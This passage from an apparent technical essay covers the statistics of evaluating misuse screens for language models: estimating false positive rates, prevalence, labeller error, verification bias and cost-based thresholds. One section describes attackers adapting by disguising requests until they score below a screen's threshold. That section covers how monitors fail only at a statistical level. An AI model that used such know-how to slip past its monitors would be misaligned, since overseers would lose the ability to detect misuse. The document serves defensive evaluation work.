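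To show by this rule that an FPR is below 0.05%, an evaluator needs 6,000 harmless cases with no false flags. A screen that only just meets the target would almost always fail this test. Even a screen with a true FPR of 0.01% would have at least one false flag 45% of the time.

Measuring the rate takes many more cases. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for the number of harmless cases:

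n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

Here r is the acceptable relative error at 95% confidence. For an FPR of 0.05%, the rule gives:

| Relative error | Range around 0.05% | Harmless cases needed | Expected false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 0.025% to 0.075% | 32,000 | 16 |
| ±25% | 0.0375% to 0.0625% | 128,000 | 64 |
| ±10% | 0.045% to 0.055% | 800,000 | 400 |

The last column depends only on r. An evaluator who wants to estimate the FPR to within ±25% needs about 64 false flags at any FPR, so testing a screen with a tenth of the FPR takes ten times as many harmless cases. In Berlin's test on credit card fraud, 13 of 139,315 legitimate transactions crossed a threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.01%. The exact 95% interval for the FPR was 0.0050% to 0.0160%, so even with this large sample the upper limit was about three times the lower.

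Most of these cases don't need a label, which makes the numbers less daunting. An evaluator can run the screen on 128,000 random exchanges and have people read only those it flags. At an FPR of 0.05%, they would read about 64 false flags and a few true ones. Nearly all the unflagged exchanges are harmless, so counting them all as harmless hardly changes the FPR's denominator. This works for FPR and precision but not for recall, because the missed attacks are among the exchanges that nobody reads.

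### Estimating prevalence

*Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that medical researchers with case-control data typically take prevalence from the literature. Little has been published on the prevalence of most kinds of AI misuse, so an operator has to estimate it from its own traffic. The estimate depends on whether the operator counts messages or users. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.07% of users over a week. A screen that scores messages needs the per-message figure. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods improved.

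Simple random sampling is very inefficient when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, people would have to label about a million exchanges to find 100 harmful ones, and the estimated prevalence would still be uncertain by about 20% either way. A better design samples high-scoring exchanges more often and gives them less weight in the estimate. An exchange that is ten times as likely as another to be sampled counts a tenth as much. The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor, as long as every exchange has some chance of selection.

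Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind at Pinterest. It samples content with a probability based on the number of views and a risk score. Compared with sampling by views alone, adding the score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. But relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate less precise, because a few low-scoring cases can dominate it. In a simulation, weighting by the fourth power of the score made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself.

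A simpler option is to take equal samples from each range of scores. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of meetings with firms. Labelling 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the score distribution, rather than a random sample, cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014, but that of the precision estimate only from 0.045 to 0.036. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two designs by dividing cases into groups and then favouring informative scores within each group. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, the combined design had about a ninth of the mean squared error of random sampling. On a second set of digits, score-based sampling without groups did better.

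Sampling by score helps much less with harmful exchanges that the screen scores low. Suppose an operator can label 3,000 of a million exchanges and the true distribution matches the five-bin example. A random sample would probably contain no harmful exchanges. If people instead label all 1,060 in the top bin and 940 from the fourth, they will find all 60 harmful exchanges in the first group and one or two of the fourth bin's 25. The last 1,000 labels go to the bottom three bins, which hold 15 harmful exchanges among 980,000. People will probably find none of these, and the operator would then estimate that the bottom bins contain no harm and that the top bin's recall is about 70%, when it is actually 60%. If they found one, it would count as 980 in the estimate, and the estimated recall would fall to about 6%.

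*Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025) shows this problem in an estimate of hate crimes from police reports. A model flagged 4,964 cases that the police had not. People labelled a random 200 of these and found 104 hate crimes, which implies about 2,600 in that group. Neither the police nor the model had flagged another 1.46 million cases, and a sample of 200 from these contained no hate crimes. If this had been a simple random sample, the rule of three would have allowed a rate of up to 1.5%, or about 22,000 hate crimes. The researchers favoured cases to which the model gave a higher probability, so a number that large is less plausible if the model ranks cases well. The sample still can't rule out hate crimes to which the model gave a probability close to zero.

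Errors by the labeller are the other main difficulty. If a labeller has its own recall and FPR, then

measured prevalence = recall × ρ + FPR × (1 − ρ)

Dobi and colleagues point out that the FPR dominates when violations are rare. Suppose ρ is 0.01% and a language model labels the sample with 90% recall and an FPR of 0.1%. The measured prevalence is 0.109%, almost 11 times the true value. The Rogan–Gladen correction solves the equation for ρ:

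ρ = (measured prevalence − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

With the exact error rates, this returns 0.01%. But if the evaluator believes the labeller's FPR is 0.11% instead of 0.10%, the corrected prevalence is slightly below zero. The correction is useful only when the labeller's FPR is small compared with ρ or known very precisely. For a misuse screen, people therefore need to check the positive labels, which are few enough to read.

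### When labels are wrong or missing

Some cases that an evaluator labels harmless are actually harmful. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined 8 of the 143 false positives that one version of a defence had added. One was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system, which the defence was right to flag. A sample of eight is too small to estimate how common such labelling errors are, but even a few can matter in the tail. If one of the two harmless cases in the top bin of the five-bin example were really harmful, the estimated FPR would halve and precision would rise from 5.7% to about 11%, while AUC would hardly change.

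Rereading the flagged negatives takes little work, but it can bias the results in favour of the screen that flagged them. It corrects labelling errors that counted against that screen, but not mislabelled attacks that the screen missed. When comparing two screens, an evaluator should reread the negatives that either one flagged and apply every correction to both.

Experts can disagree as well. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, the clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Spotting misuse is a different task, but borderline requests may cause similar disagreement, and they are likely to be common near the threshold.

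A flag rate on unlabelled traffic isn't an FPR, because some of the flags are right. The equation for measured prevalence applies here too, with the screen as the labeller:

f = recall × ρ + FPR × (1 − ρ)

Suppose a screen flags 0.05% of traffic and has 90% recall. If 0.01% of traffic is harmful, the FPR is about 0.041% and precision is 18%. If 0.05% is harmful, the FPR is about 0.005% and precision is 90%. An evaluator who treats all traffic as harmless counts correct flags as false positives, and so overstates the FPR most for the screens with the highest precision.

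Labels often exist only for flagged cases. An operator who reviews only flagged cases never sees a missed attack, so recall on the reviewed cases is always 100%. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan was abnormal for 50 of the 55 with disease, an apparent recall of 91%.

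The standard correction scales the biopsy results in each group up to the whole group. If biopsies found disease in 50 of 75 patients with abnormal scans, about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans have it. If they found it in 5 of 40 patients with normal scans, about 50 of all 400 have it. The corrected recall is then 67 out of 117, or 57%. This figure depends heavily on the five biopsied cases that the scan missed. With one such case instead of five, recall would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%.

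AUC estimates become unstable when only a few cases, mostly high-scoring ones, are verified. Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the disease and the true AUC was 0.75. When every patient had a definitive diagnosis, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.728 and 0.774. When only about 10% had one, mostly those with high test results, the corrected estimates ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. The problem would be worse for a misuse screen because harm is much rarer. Testing with deliberate attacks avoids the problem, since the evaluator knows they are harmful whether or not the screen flags them, but it measures recall only on attacks that someone thought to try.

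### When users adapt to the screen

Most of the statistical tools discussed so far come from medicine, where diseases don't change in response to the test, but people who misuse a model can rephrase a request until it passes. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) describes the general problem, called strategic classification, in which people alter their data to get the decision they want, whatever their true label. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) says this creates a feedback loop between users and institutions, and gives fraud detection as an example. Evaluations often leave out adaptation. Abbasi and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt, and only one of the eleven evaluations they audited tested adaptive attackers.

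The five-bin example shows how adaptation affects different measures. Suppose the operator flags the top bin, and attackers learn to disguise half of the harmful exchanges that used to land there. In one version, the disguised exchanges score just below the threshold, in the fourth bin. In the other, they look ordinary and fall into the bottom bin. Prevalence and harmless traffic stay the same in both versions.

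| | Before | Disguised requests in the fourth bin | Disguised requests in the bottom bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.972 | 0.969 | 0.777 |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Recall at 2% FPR | 85% | 85% | 55% |
| Risk in the top bin | 5.7% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Risk in the fourth bin | 0.13% | 0.29% | 0.13% |
| R-squared | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Standardised partial U, riskiest 2% | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
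| Share of traffic in the top bin | 0.106% | 0.103% | 0.103% |

The operator loses half of its recall in both versions. The first is probably more common, since an attacker only has to get below the threshold. AUC barely changes in that version. Recall at 2% FPR doesn't change, so the operator could regain the lost recall by lowering the threshold if it could handle about 19 times as many flags. In the second version, the operator would need a better screen. The partial U is higher in the second version, even though more harm falls outside the riskiest 2%, because the index doesn't count harm outside its range.

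All the figures in the table assume that the evaluator has new attacks to test. AUC and recall calculated on the old attacks would stay the same. An index built on risks can also mislead if the operator keeps using the old conversion from scores to risks. The top bin would still have a stated risk of 5.7%, twice the true figure, and the distribution of scores would look almost unchanged because nearly all exchanges are harmless. A predictiveness curve drawn from current traffic and old risks would therefore look as good as before, as would a partial total gain or R-squared calculated from it.

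The FPR is more durable because it doesn't depend on attacks. Berlin argues that harmful inputs drift quickly while benign ones stay comparatively stable, and so calibrates each new version of a classifier to FPR instead of risk. On this scale, a score of 0.5 always means that 0.1% of benign cases score at least as high, and 0.7 means that 0.01% do. A threshold keeps its meaning when the developer retrains the classifier, and the calibration needs no harmful cases. But the calibration doesn't measure recall, so Berlin compares detection rates at a fixed FPR separately.

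Harmless users may adapt too. A security researcher whose questions keep triggering the screen may learn to avoid certain words or switch to another model. The measured FPR would then fall even though the screen had not improved. New features and new groups of users also change harmless traffic, so an operator should replace its harmless sample from time to time, though less urgently than its attack sample.

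The screen can also change prevalence, which falls if blocked attackers give up and rises if they try again. Suppose each attempt has an independent 90% chance of being caught and attackers keep trying until one attempt succeeds. They will need ten attempts on average, so they will send ten times as much harmful traffic as they would without the screen. Recall per exchange is still 90%, but every attacker eventually gets through. An evaluator can detect this by grouping exchanges by user and measuring how many attackers the screen stops before their first success.

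## Choosing a threshold and a summary from the costs of error

Neither AUC nor the tail summaries account for the harm a false flag does, so decision analysts argue that no area under a curve, whole or partial, should settle whether to run a screen. Van Calster and colleagues find no decision-analytic basis for partial AUC, because the FPR a user should tolerate depends on prevalence and recall. They would instead weigh the harm a classifier prevents at a given threshold against the harm it causes there.

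### When a flag is worth its cost

Let B be the gain from stopping a harmful exchange, compared with letting it through, and C the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging an exchange with risk r gains rB on average and costs (1 − r)C. The operator should therefore flag it when rB is greater than (1 − r)C, which is the same as

r > C / (B + C)

Rousson and Zumbrunn derive this rule for medical treatment in *Decision curve analysis revisited*. It depends only on the ratio B/C, so the operator doesn't need to assign a separate value to each outcome. If stopping a harmful exchange is worth 1,000 false alarms, the risk threshold is about 0.1%, and if it is worth 10, the threshold is 9.1%.

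The ratio depends on the action as well as the harm, so the risk threshold for a second automated check should be much lower than the threshold for blocking a user.

The rule applies to the risk of each exchange, not to the average risk of all flagged exchanges. In the five-bin example with B/C at 500, the risk threshold is 0.2%, and the operator should flag only the top bin. Flagging the top two bins gives a precision of 0.42%, which is above the threshold, but the fourth bin has a risk of only 0.13%. Per million exchanges, flagging the fourth bin stops 25 harmful ones, enough to justify 12,500 false alarms, but it causes about 19,000.

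The rule also identifies a point on the ROC curve. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that the operator should stop lowering the threshold where the curve's slope falls to (1 − ρ)/ρ × C/B. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and a B/C of 1,000, that slope is 10, so a 0.1 percentage point increase in FPR is worthwhile only if it raises recall by at least 1 percentage point.

A limit on the FPR gives less guidance when a screen has several thresholds, because many combinations can give the same FPR. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* uses one threshold for users' requests and another for the model's assistance. It fixes the gap between the two in advance, then moves both together until the share of benign sessions flagged meets the target. The cost rule would determine both thresholds, because the least risky case that each one flags should have a risk of C/(B + C).

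### Net benefit and the decision curve

The total gain from a screen is B times the number of true flags minus C times the number of false ones. Charles Sanders Peirce proposed this calculation in 1884 for judging predictions. Dividing it by B and by the number of exchanges gives net benefit, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* writes in a form that suits case-control data:

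net benefit = ρ × recall − (1 − ρ) × FPR × C/B

Screens A and B, with 80% and 10% recall at an FPR of 0.1%, each wrongly flag about 1,000 exchanges per million. If the gain B is 1,000 times C, Screen A gains 80 × 1,000 − 1,000, or about 79,000 in units of C, and Screen B gains about 9,000. If B is only 10 times C, Screen A loses about 200 and Screen B about 900, so neither should run at that threshold, whatever its AUC. A stricter threshold would not help, because each of Screen A's flags has a risk of 7.4% and each of Screen B's has a risk of 1.0%, both below the required 9.1%.

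In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin proposed plotting a model's net benefit against the risk threshold. They assumed that the lowest risk at which a patient would choose treatment reveals how the patient weighs a missed disease against unnecessary treatment. A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Plotting this decision curve requires only the data used to test the model, and the curve shows the range of thresholds over which the model is useful.

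Analysts compare the curve with two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one, which for a misuse screen mean flagging everything and flagging nothing. The next table gives points on the decision curves of Screens A and B. Net benefit is the number of harmful exchanges stopped per million, after a deduction for false alarms, so flagging nothing always scores 0.

| B/C | Risk threshold | Screen A, 0.1% FPR | Screen B, 0.1% FPR | Screen B, 20% FPR | Flag everything |
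|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | −20 | −90 | −19,898 | −99,890 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 70 | 0 | −1,900 | −9,899 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 79 | 9 | −100 | −900 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 79.9 | 9.9 | 80.0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 80 | 10 | 98 | 90 |

Screen A is worth running once B/C exceeds 12.5, and it remains the better screen until B/C reaches about 9,950. Above that, the operator would do better to use Screen B and flag a fifth of all traffic. This could work if flagged traffic only gets a light second check, but not if it is blocked. A service that blocked a fifth of its traffic would soon lose its users, so C would not stay constant.

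A model with a high AUC can still be of little use, as a medical example shows. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours. The AUC was 0.91. At the commonly recommended risk threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit was 0.44. Based on the counts they report, giving every woman the more extensive surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. Using ADNEX instead added the equivalent of 1.4 correctly treated malignancies per hundred women. The gain was small because almost half the women had a malignant tumour and the threshold was low, so operating extensively on everyone was already close to the best policy.

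Decision curves normally apply the risk threshold to the model's predicted risks, so miscalibration lowers net benefit. ADNEX underestimated risk in this group, and the threshold that minimised the total cost of errors was 6% rather than 10%. If a classifier's scores aren't risks, an evaluator can instead calculate the total cost at every score threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total, preferably using different data from the final test. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares decision curves with cost curves, which plot this minimum cost against C/(B + C). A second line shows the cost when the model's scores are treated as true risks, so the gap between the lines is the cost added by miscalibration.

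### Sampling error matters less for some decisions

An operator may not need a precise estimate of a strict screen's FPR, which is hard to get. If two of 2,000 harmless cases cross Screen A's threshold, the 95% interval for the FPR again runs from 0.012% to 0.36%. But at a B/C of 1,000, the net gain per million exchanges is between 76,400 and 79,900, because even 3,600 false alarms subtract little from the benefit of stopping 80 harmful exchanges. At a B/C of 20, the same interval would include both a gain and a loss, so the evaluator would need many more harmless cases.

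Some decision analysts argue that confidence intervals are largely irrelevant, since one should choose the option with the best expected result whether one is 51% or 99% sure that it is better. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, reply that a clinician may want more certainty before changing an accepted practice, and that an interval can show whether more research is worthwhile. Both reasons apply to an operator considering whether to replace a working screen.

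### The costs hidden in other measures

An evaluator who doesn't state a cost ratio usually adopts one anyway. Accuracy, for example, counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences used accuracy.

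AUC implies a range of cost ratios. Flores and colleagues restate the statistician David Hand's result that, for a calibrated model, AUC averages the cost of errors over many risk thresholds, weighting each by how often the model gives that risk. The model therefore determines how much each kind of error matters. In the five-bin example, 90% of traffic is in the bottom two bins, where the risk is 0.0015% or less. So 90% of the weight in AUC goes to thresholds that make sense only if stopping one harmful exchange is worth at least 67,000 false alarms.

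*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which weights the FPR on ordinary prompts 10 times as heavily as missed attacks, also implies a cost ratio. The average cost of errors per exchange is

(1 − ρ) × FPR × C + ρ × (1 − recall) × B

For this to match the weights, (1 − ρ)C must be 10 times ρB, so B/C is about 1/(10ρ). This ratio is 1,000, as given earlier, if 1 in 10,000 prompts is an attack, and 100,000 if 1 in a million is. When the researchers raised the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5, they in effect decided that each attack mattered five times as much.

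Keeping the weights fixed as attacks become rarer treats each attack as worse. A developer who believes that stopping an attack is worth 1,000 false alarms at any prevalence should use weights of 10 to 1 when the prevalence is 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 to 1 when it is 1 in a million.

The study's low weight on hard negatives (2, compared with 50 for ordinary prompts) can mislead in a similar way, by making it seem that wrongly flagging a security question hardly matters. If only 1% of harmless traffic is such questions, the weights treat each wrongly flagged question as about four times as bad as a wrongly flagged ordinary prompt. The two are equally bad when hard negatives make up about 4% of harmless traffic. The researchers said occasional flags on hard negatives were acceptable, so they may not have intended the heavier penalty.

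### When nobody agrees on the costs

The obvious objection is that B is unknown and disputed. A security researcher whose work is interrupted and an official responsible for public safety will not agree on how many false alarms are acceptable to stop one attack. Doctors have a milder version of this problem. Clinicians from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5%, which means accepting up to 19 false positives per true positive, to 40%, which means accepting up to 1.5.

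An evaluator can often choose a screen without resolving the disagreement. Vickers and colleagues calculated a decision curve for 740 men with raised PSA, of whom 192 had prostate cancer. At thresholds from about 10% to 90%, using a statistical model to decide who should have a biopsy was better than biopsying every man or none. They judged that most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%, so the model was useful across the plausible range. Similarly, two people who put B/C at 20 and 5,000 should both prefer Screen A to Screen B.

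If the curves cross within the plausible range, the evaluator can average the cost of errors over that range. Flores and colleagues propose versions of two standard scores, the Brier score and log loss, that do this. The evaluator moves every stated risk outside the range to the nearest limit, computes the ordinary score, and subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment. The result is the average cost of errors over the range, provided that the classifier's outputs are meant as probabilities. The log-loss version spreads the weight almost evenly over the logarithm of B/C, which suits misuse because plausible ratios can differ by factors of ten or more. Over ratios from 100 to 10,000, Screen A leaves 22% of the loss that would occur with no screen, while Screen B leaves 78%, even if the operator resets Screen B's threshold for each ratio.

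Restricting the range of thresholds can change which model performs best. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the range of published recommendations for preventive treatment. A model trained for a 2% threshold had the lowest cost of errors in this range, although its AUC was 0.591, compared with 0.606 for the best of the others, and its ordinary Brier score was much worse.

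An uncertain prevalence adds less difficulty than one might expect. When harm is rare, a screen's net gain per exchange, in units of C, is close to

(ρB/C) × recall − FPR

Prevalence and the cost ratio enter the calculation only as a product, so overestimating ρ tenfold has the same effect as overestimating B/C tenfold. The evaluator can therefore set a single range for ρB/C, the average harm per exchange measured in false alarms. The Gemini weights are equivalent to setting it at 0.1. Rousson and Zumbrunn suggest drawing separate decision curves for several prevalences, or plotting net benefit against prevalence at a fixed threshold. Either is clearer if an operator is confident about B/C and unsure only of ρ.

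### When a few cases carry most of the harm

A more serious objection is that harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few exchanges may account for most of it. A single value of B then hides the differences in severity that matter most. Suppose Screen A catches 80 frauds, each worth 100 false alarms, while Screen B catches nine such frauds and one request for help with a weapon, worth 100,000. Screen A's net gain is 7,000 and Screen B's is 99,900. One exchange reverses the ranking, and a test set drawn from real traffic is unlikely to contain enough such exchanges to estimate their frequency well.

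The evaluator can divide harm into severity classes, each with its own B, prevalence and recall. If a screen gives separate risks r_1, r_2 and so on for each class, the rule becomes to flag when

r_1 B_1 + r_2 B_2 + … > (probability of harmless) × C

With the values above, a 0.01% chance of a weapons request counts as much as a 10% chance of fraud. This weighting keeps a large number of frauds from hiding poor recall on weapons requests, but it doesn't make B easier to estimate for the worst class. For that class, an operator may prefer to set a limit on false alarms and then maximize recall, as Anthropic did when it fixed the flag rate on WildChat. The accepted flag rate still implies a value for B, which the operator can calculate and consider.

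When the review budget is fixed, the cost ratio doesn't affect which screen is best. If people will review exactly K flags and t of them are harmful, the gain is tB − (K − t)C, or t(B + C) − KC. Only t differs between screens, so the screen with the most harmful exchanges among its top K has the largest gain. Flores and colleagues prove in general that net benefit ranks models as recall does when K is fixed. The cost ratio still determines whether the last few reviews are worth doing.

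Budgets are rarely completely rigid. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers calculate the net benefit that remains when resources run short, using intensive-care beds as their example. The hospital can recover some of the lost benefit by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, but Singh and colleagues attach a higher penalty to false positives in those beds. An operator could treat on-call experts the same way, setting a higher C, and therefore a higher risk threshold, for cases sent to them when the regular reviewers are busy.

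### A procedure for choosing and reporting

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster et al., 2025) reviews 32 measures and recommends reporting AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the event. These are a good basis for evaluating a misuse screen, although the plots need logarithmic axes and AUC should be reported with a measure that covers low false positive rates. The best main summary depends on the task.

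| Task | Main summary | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing prototypes | Log-space AUROC over the FPRs at which the screen might run | AUC, recall at both ends of the range, number of harmless cases in the tail |
| Setting a threshold | Net benefit over a range of ρB/C | Risk just above the threshold, FPR with its interval, recall for each severity class |
| Ordering a review queue | Harmful cases among the first k flags, weighted by severity | Recall of the whole queue, and the partial U if reviewers read everything but delay matters |
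| Reporting to outsiders | Recall and FPR at the deployed threshold, by type of case | Flag rate in real traffic, counts behind each rate, assumed prevalence, decision curve |

Vickers and colleagues note that decision curves come late in a model's development, and that measures of discrimination and calibration are more useful earlier because they show where the model needs improvement. Log-space AUROC can be computed without specifying the costs of errors, and its range can be set to exclude FPRs that no operator would accept. If two prototypes' ROC curves cross within that range, the developer should keep both until the likely threshold is clearer.

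To set the threshold, the operator can then work through these steps:

1. Decide what a flag will do, and use the cost of doing it wrongly as the unit C.
2. For each severity class, agree on the lowest and highest plausible values of ρB/C.
3. On validation data weighted to match real traffic, calculate net benefit at each candidate threshold for several values in that range.
4. Reject any threshold with a negative net benefit throughout the range, and choose one that stays close to the best across it. If none has a positive net benefit, try a cheaper action or a better screen.
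5. Measure recall and FPR again on new data at the chosen threshold, and check that the flags fit the review budget.

Outsiders can apply their own costs when a screen's FPR and recall are published, because the screen breaks even at a given threshold when ρB/C equals FPR/recall. On short prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary requests and caught 91.4% of attacks. If 1 in 10,000 prompts is an attack, blocking everything it flags is worthwhile only if stopping one attack justifies wrongly blocking more than 33 prompts.
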